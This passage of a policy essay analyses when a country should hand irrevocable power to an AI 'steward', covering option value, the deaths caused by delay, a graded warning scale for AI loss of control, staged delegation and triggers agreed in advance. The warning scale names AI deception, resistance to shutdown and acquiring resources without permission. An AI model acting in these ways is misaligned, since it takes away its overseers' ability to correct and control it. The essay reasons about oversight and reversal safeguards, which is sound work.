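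In the first period of the example, an irrevocable handover yields 10 whether the steward is good or bad, so the country can't learn from outcome data which kind it has and must rely on the other indicators. Waiting may not reveal this either. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original argument assumed information would arrive whatever people decided. A country that only postponed the handover might learn little about how the steward would behave. A small trial might give a bad steward no opportunity to do harm, so the trial has to resemble the full handover closely enough to be informative but remain easy to end.

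Evidence on the size of quasi-option value is thin and mixed. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a small survey about water quality at a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more first was worth more than three-quarters of what people were willing to pay. For a steward, too, the estimates of 6, 10 and −100 could affect the decision more than any refinement of the theory.

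### What waiting costs

The argument against this caution is that a good steward would save lives, and people who die while the country waits can't be brought back. Suppose a full handover would prevent 2 per cent of the example country's 90,000 yearly deaths, or 1,800, and a reversible one would prevent 60 per cent as many, or 1,080. If the steward was good all along, a five-year trial of the reversible handover would mean 3,600 more deaths than a full handover.

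Irreversibility alone can't settle the matter, because both options carry some. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. A defender of caution can reply that a country can still change its policy after deaths during a trial, but not after lock-in. That difference justifies giving lock-in extra weight, because lock-in could also cost lives for generations. The 3,600 deaths would still be irreversible, and whoever proposes the trial should have to state that number.

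Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, similarly argues that a firm should commit to an investment only when the expected loss from waiting exceeds the expected value of the information gained. Trials of a steward should therefore not run indefinitely. Suppose the country in the example could repeat the reversible period, earning 6 each time, and would know for certain at the end whether the steward was good. Suppose also that a bad steward with irrevocable power causes its loss of 100 once and yields nothing afterwards. The advantage over an immediate irrevocable handover is 6 units after one trial period, 3 after two and nothing after three. A longer trial would be worse than an immediate handover, even with perfect knowledge at the end.

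A government can also be so cautious that it never widens a good steward's powers, for example if it insists on the nearly 3,000 catastrophe-free years needed to show that the yearly risk is below 0.1 per cent. It should instead state beforehand which tests the steward must pass to gain wider powers, and accept that some risk would remain.

Critics of precaution fear that governments will often act on dangers that turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that writers had called false alarms. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four qualified: swine flu in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of maize. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the evidence was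 still uncertain or disputed.

Four out of 88 is probably too low an estimate of how often people raise false alarms. The definition excludes scares that never led to regulation, and some of the disputed cases may yet prove harmless. One of the four mistaken precautions, the American response to swine flu in 1976, also caused some deaths. But the study weakens the claim that regulators have a long record of banning harmless things, because much of its list came from the critics' own examples.

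### Responses that increase with the evidence

Graded responses let a country act early without dismissing a steward on weak evidence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale of warning levels for AI loss of control, modelled on government systems for terrorism and cyberattacks. The scale is based on seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission.

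| Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning behaviour anywhere |
| 1 | Warning behaviour only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that agree |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two kinds of behaviour in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more kinds together, concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down and corrections no longer work |

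The scale would give engineers and ministers a common vocabulary, but it has gaps as a warning system for a steward. It measures how AI systems behave, so a perfectly obedient steward could stay at level 0 while doctors lost their skills and parliament lost control of the budget. Measurable harm appears only at level 4, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous systems may already be in use at scale by then. They also warn that AI systems may act faster than people can respond, and that control could be lost in ways nobody has foreseen. Their report leaves detailed countermeasures to later publications, so a country that adopted the scale would still have to decide what each level should trigger.

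The example country could combine behaviour with the other indicators and attach a response and an expiry date to each step.

| Evidence | Automatic response | When the response ends |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator crosses its threshold | An independent team repeats the measurement within a month | After three months, unless the team confirms the result |
| A second indicator, with separate data, agrees | The steward gets no new powers, and hospitals and the grid train more staff | After a year, unless the overseers publish new evidence |
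| Repeated tests confirm the danger, or the time needed to restore human control approaches its limit | People or a reserve system take over one service at a time | When the steward passes its original entry tests again |

Under the cost and loss rule, one alarm that is right 15 per cent of the time easily justifies the first response and perhaps the second, but the third needs much stronger evidence. The expiry dates protect a good steward from restrictions that would otherwise stay in place through neglect.

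The steward's own powers should expire too. If its authority over the hospitals ended every four years unless parliament renewed it, power would return to people by default. But parliament can refuse renewal only if the hospitals could manage without the steward, so the charter should require a successful reversal drill before each vote. The renewal dates for hospitals, the grid and the budget should be far enough apart that the country never has to replace the steward in all three at once.

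Delegation can also begin in stages. The steward might run one district's hospitals, then a quarter of the country's, then most of them, moving on only when the indicators are within their limits and the alarms have detected planted faults. A serious fault in the first district would harm only a small part of the country. This method is weakest for harms that depend on scale. While people still run most hospitals without the steward, the country doesn't become dependent on it, and a single update can't stop every hospital. Success in the early stages is therefore little evidence about the last stage, which is a good reason to delay that stage longest or to leave some hospitals out permanently.

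### Agreeing on triggers beforehand

If Parliament waits for a warning before debating what to do, as governments did with asbestos, a lack of political will may delay action. The European Environment Agency studied asbestos, radiation, chemicals that damage the ozone layer and other cases, and concluded that a lack of political will seemed to delay action even more than a lack of trusted information. Prevention usually burdens identifiable people soon, and they object, while the harm from doing nothing comes later and is spread more widely.

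These delays could be very long. Governments applied what scientists knew about smoking and lung cancer to protect the public only after more than 40 years of research and argument. A warning that called for action on ozone-damaging chemicals came in 1974. Johnson & Johnson stopped using them in its aerosols in 1977, eight years before scientists discovered the ozone hole, so at least one company found the early evidence sufficient.

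Governments have sometimes acted quickly, as when four to seven cases of very rare cancers or damaged sperm production were enough to bring regulation of the drug DES, the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP. But those cases involved identifiable victims with unusual conditions, and there would be no such victims if parliament lost control of the budget.

The agency's case studies can't show how often early warnings are right, because the first volume included only hazards for which governments had ignored warnings that later proved correct. An alarm tested only on collapses has the same limitation. Five of the 34 case studies in the two volumes describe precautionary action. The studies are better evidence of why governments hesitate, and those reasons would probably grow stronger as more people came to depend on the steward.

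Parliament should therefore agree on the triggers before the handover, when nobody yet depends on the steward and nobody knows which indicator will set off an alarm. Each trigger should name the measurement, the threshold, who collects the data, the required response and its deadline. For example, if two successive tests by the independent office showed that young doctors' unaided scores were at least ten points below the sealed baseline, every hospital would have to restore a fixed number of hours of unaided practice within six months. The money for this would already be in a reserve fund that the steward could not spend.

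A fixed trigger can be wrong, for example if the doctors' scores fell because medicine had changed and the old test no longer measured anything useful. Parliament should be able to suspend a response, but only by a public vote, with written reasons and for a limited time. Without such a vote, the response would go ahead. Overseers should also count the suspensions. If parliament suspended the response to the same trigger every year, either the threshold would be badly chosen or the country would no longer be willing to act on it, and the independent office should find out which.
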